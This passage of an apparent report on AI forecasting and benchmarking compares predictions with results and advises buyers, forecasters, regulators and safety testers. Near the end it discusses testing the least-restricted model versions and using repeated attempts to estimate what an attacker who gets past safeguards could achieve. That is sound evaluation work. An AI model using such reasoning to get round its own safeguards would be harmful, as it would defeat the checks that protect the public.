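| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

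Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, yet he expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. He says he was wrong partly because it wasn't clear in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often predicted a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise in the middle of the range. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, the odds of solving a FrontierMath problem rose about 23-fold, which took the score from 40% to 94%. The same increase in odds would raise a score of 2% to only 32%.

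The misses were larger for open research problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI wouldn't solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI checked a survey about progress in 2025 and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, while the actual result was 40.7%. The median was also close on software repair, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The survey looked at most a year ahead, which may partly explain why it did better. Todd's results are still good evidence that cautious forecasts can be wrong.

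Some forecasts are hard to score because the record is unclear. Epoch AI gives the starting point for FrontierMath as 2%, or 24% after OpenAI's o3, and the two produce very different trends. Epoch AI also had to change the 2025 result for OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its assessment.

A model's time horizon also depends on which tasks are used. METR changed its tasks in January 2026, and the new ones raised GPT-5's horizon at 50% success by 55%. If they had a similar effect at 80%, forecasters who had the old tasks in mind were closer than they appear in the table. A forecast question should therefore specify the test version, the tester and the settings that will count, and what happens if the tester revises the test.

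### What different users should track

For a buyer, the overall leader matters less than the best model at an acceptable cost. Fable 5.2 scores eight points more than GPT-6.2 Sol and costs about $25.60 more per task. If each point means one more success per hundred tasks, Fable 5.2 is worth the extra cost only when a failure costs more than about $320. A buyer should check this on a sample of their own work, at the effort level they plan to use and with the fallback they will have. The check is worth repeating after a large improvement or a change in price or safeguards, but not after every new record.

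Forecasters need long, consistent series more than the latest ranking. They should keep the original scores as well as any combined index, because an index can change when its publisher revises the method. Recording failed and middling models also helps, since a list of only record-holders will contain too many lucky results.

Public rankings leave out much of what a regulator needs. A regulator should record the underlying model separately from the product, because changing a product's filter can move its score by ten points without any new training. The regulator also needs figures for unreleased models and training compute.

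Safety testers should choose which version of a model to test based on the danger they are worried about. They should test the product with its safeguards on to find out what a member of the public could do today, and the version with the fewest restrictions to find out what someone could do after stealing the model or getting past the safeguards.

The number of attempts a test allows should also match the danger being measured. In Kaliaperumal's mathematics experiment, the model solved 58 of the 100 problems with a single answer, but at least one of four further answers was right on 79. Extra attempts don't help a customer who can't tell which answer is right, but they often help an attacker, because a successful break-in is obvious. A test that allows only one attempt will therefore understate the risk of an attack.

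Testers with a limited budget must choose between running more tasks and running the model at higher effort. On the October index, Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 per task at low effort and $10.04 at maximum, so $1,000 would pay for about 1,000 tasks at low effort or 100 at maximum. If its index scores are treated as success rates, the low-effort test would give about 35%, with an interval of ±3 points, and the maximum-effort test about 58%, ±10 points. A safety tester who relied on the low-effort result would badly underestimate what the model can do, despite the narrower interval.
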